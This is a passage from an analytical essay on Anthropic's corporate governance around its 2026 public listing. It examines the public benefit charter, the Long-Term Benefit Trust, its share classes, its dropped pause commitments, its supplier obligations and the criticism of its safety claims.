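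Anthropic's directors have the ordinary balancing duty, so they must take shareholders' returns into account even when deciding whether to release a risky model. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, because two attorneys general insisted on it. Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not need their consent to its structure.

### What Anthropic told investors

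On the S-1's cover page, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic also states that holders of Class A stock, the only kind on sale to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

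Before its listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which can give to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. The board of a public benefit corporation can justify a gift of that size by the good it does, without connecting it to profit.

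In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors still bought 980 million shares, though nobody knows what they would have paid for the same business with an ordinary charter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, a long and costly pause could surprise shareholders more than it should.

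These warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor who knew that the company might put safety ahead of profit would struggle to claim fraud if it did. But a false statement in the filing would be riskier than one on the company's website. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead.

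### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue directors for balancing the three interests badly, and Anthropic's listing made it far easier for them to qualify. Shareholders in a private PBC need a 2% stake, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected in October. Shareholders in a listed PBC need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. A pension fund that wants more caution or a hedge fund that wants more profit could meet that test.

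The test depends on how many shares an investor owns. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, so both would qualify even though their shares carry no vote on general matters. Any investor that qualifies would still have to overcome the statute's safe harbor, which protected the directors of MPower.

The trust probably can't bring such a claim by itself, since its single share has no financial value and is far below both thresholds, but it can replace directors.

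### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. As Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is a purpose trust whose trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, which at first elected one of five directors and was to elect two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust can now elect and remove the directors in four of the board's seven seats.

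Class T is one of five classes in the listed company.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
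| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors by majority vote to renewable one-year terms. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. At the time of the listing, four of the five places were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier,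 a law lecturer at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust controls the board only if it fills its seats. On April 14, 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, which gave its directors a four-to-three majority. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a majority for most of the year before the listing, although it had a legal right to one.

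If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release, they could not order Anthropic to hold it back, because under the S-1 they have no authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They could ask for information, though the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They could also press the directors they chose, and replace any who refused to act. Four directors could then outvote the other three and delay the model or dismiss the chief executive.

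This could easily take longer than the release itself. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board at all. The pre-listing charter did entitle the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a slower kind of influence. The company expects the trust to make sure that the company's leaders have reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market. It does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

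### Which terms survived the listing

The rules governing the trust were still secret four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The S-1 and the final prospectus made the main terms much clearer. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

| Term | Before the listing | After the listing |
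|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Same |
| Directors chosen by the trust | Four of seven | Same, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
| Other three directors | Common shareholders chose two and preferred shareholders one | General shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
| New trustees | Chosen by the existing trustees | Same |
| Overruling the trust | Large majority of shareholders | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 |

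The last row changed most. In the original design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of an earlier charter, lists a general threshold of 75% at first and 85% from November 2024, with separate rules for the founders' stock. Stein-Perlman found in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that amending the trust's rights in the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree.

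These percentages are not necessarily the rules for the listed company. Stokel-Walker describes the current structure as very hard to change without substantial agreement among several groups. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust getting the Class T share. If that happened, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

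The founders' power could end before the trust's. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the founders' Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

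### A check on trustees or a veto over the mission?

Morley and colleagues call the shareholders' power to amend the trust "a kind of failsafe". Trustees choose their own successors, so without this power nobody else could remove them if they became careless or pursued a private cause. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who worry that mission guardians can hurt both investors and the mission, prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of this failsafe. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, they consider Anthropic the better model, though not because it has resolved the tension between mission and profit.

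Stein-Perlman took the opposite view in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. A trust that gives way whenever the investors with most of the money object will protect the mission only when doing so costs them little. He was also suspicious of a clause that lets the company and long-standing shareholders enforce the trust. He later reported advice that such a clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the trust's rules. That advice fits the usual design of a purpose trust.

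The listing has made much of this argument out of date. Public shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote while the Class F share exists, so they cannot form even a simple majority by themselves. Amazon, Google and the other holders of Class N have no general vote. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, that power has moved from Wall Street to the founders, who need the employees' support to use it.

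This makes the power less useful to outside investors as a check on the trustees, because those investors cannot start the process. It also means some of the people the trust is supposed to supervise can help disable the trust. They may well care more about the mission than a typical shareholder does, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. But each founder also owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and employees own stock too. In 2023, OpenAI staff who had sincere loyalties and a lot of money at stake forced out the directors in five days. Anthropic's structure gives a similar group a lawful way to do much the same thing.

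### Dropping the commitments to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how the company tests its models and what it will do if they reach certain levels of danger. The charter commits Anthropic to responsible development in general, and the policy contains most of the practical details. But the company can revise the policy without amending the charter. In February 2026 it removed the policy's commitments to pause even if competitors did not.

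The change did trigger some legal duties. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic had to publish the new version and justify it. The company also could not keep telling customers or investors that the old promise stood, because that would be deceptive. Its directors still had to balance the three interests when overseeing the company.

None of these duties required Anthropic to keep the promise. Directors who had informed themselves could reasonably have concluded that a pause by one company would cost shareholders a great deal and make the public no safer, but they could also reasonably have kept the promise. The safe harbor would have protected either choice. Because Anthropic was still private, shareholders would also have needed to own 2% of its stock to sue.

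If the commitment had been in the charter, Anthropic would have needed a board resolution and a shareholder vote to remove it. The founders could probably have won the vote, but the trust's directors would have had a formal chance to object.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The framework also has a threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, which applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In a November 10 amendment to its S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. An amendment a week earlier had added text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

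When Anthropic met the threshold in November, any safeguards that its current framework attaches to that threshold became legally enforceable under SB 53, for as long as they remain in the framework. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training models, because it had given up its unilateral commitments to pause nine months earlier.

Securities law also applied, because the announcement was part of the registration statement and had to be accurate. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

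These findings are in tension with Anthropic's emphasis on expectations, but they do not prove its statement false, because the policy's threshold may require a larger or different kind of acceleration than METR measured. Whether the acceleration has already happened matters legally, since a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something it expects when it has already occurred. Because Anthropic published the announcement, its directors would also find it hard to argue in a later oversight case that nobody had warned them.

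### Contracts that make a pause expensive

Anthropic's most specific legal obligations are to its suppliers. It has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which at that rate would come to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due.

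A supplier can demand payment without balancing competing interests. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still owe money for its computers, although it could use them to serve existing customers. A long pause that let competitors take those customers could therefore threaten the company's survival, and its directors would have good legal grounds to consider that risk.

The listing also made a short pause more affordable. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales after fees and expenses, enough to meet the whole year's commitments without any revenue. Several suppliers bought stock at the same time, but all of it was Class N. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, but that this isn't evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

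### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

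The statement is a judgment about Anthropic's conduct, and it could be right even if the company has met all its legal duties. Its central factual claim has good support. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Anthropic answers that it can influence how the technology develops only if it is among the leaders. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only by also leading in technology and sales. On slowing down, Mowshowitz reports that the company is willing to have outside evaluators work inside it but thinks other measures will do no good unless the whole industry adopts them. When Axios reported on November 24 that some Anthropic employees thought the company's strongest internal models were too unsafe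 to release, Anthropic responded that it may slow down or hold back.

The argument for staying in the lead is reasonable, since a careful company that stops may leave AI development to careless ones. But every leading developer can make it, and it doesn't specify how fast is too fast. It also makes the trust less important than it seems, because the trust exists for cases in which safety and commercial success conflict. If the two really go together, ordinary directors would protect both.

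Eric Ries is more favorable to Anthropic and argues that its structure has helped it resist pressure. The same structure would have helped Whole Foods against Jana Partners. An activist at Anthropic could persuade every holder of Class A stock and still lose the general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%, and could not win the trust's four seats either. But the founders' votes protect whatever they decide, so they could refuse to increase safety spending as well as refuse to cut it. Founders at many other technology companies, including Meta, also have extra votes, so Ries's case for Anthropic has to rest on what the trust adds.

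### What evidence would separate these views

The best evidence for Ries would be a decision in which Anthropic gave up a large sum for safety, investors or managers objected, and the trust's directors determined the outcome. A decision that the founders already favored would be much weaker evidence. Critics would have a stronger case if the company had made an important change over the trustees' objections or without consulting them.

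The February decision is the obvious one to examine. Board minutes could show whether the directors asked for evidence that a pause by one company would be useless, whether any trustee disagreed, and how much of the discussion concerned revenue. If the trustees studied the question and agreed with the change, the trust may have worked as designed, even though its critics dislike the result.

Comparing Anthropic with its competitors would also help. If Anthropic tests its models for longer than developers with ordinary charters do, and delays more of them for similar dangers, its structure or its people are probably making some difference. Separating the two would require watching what happens after several founders leave. Outsiders could also test Anthropic's claim that it would slow down if others did, if the company published the terms on which it would accept a joint pause and let them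 check whether it kept to those terms.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research because, it said, publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a responsible reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's and Anthropic's word about the risk that worries the critics most.
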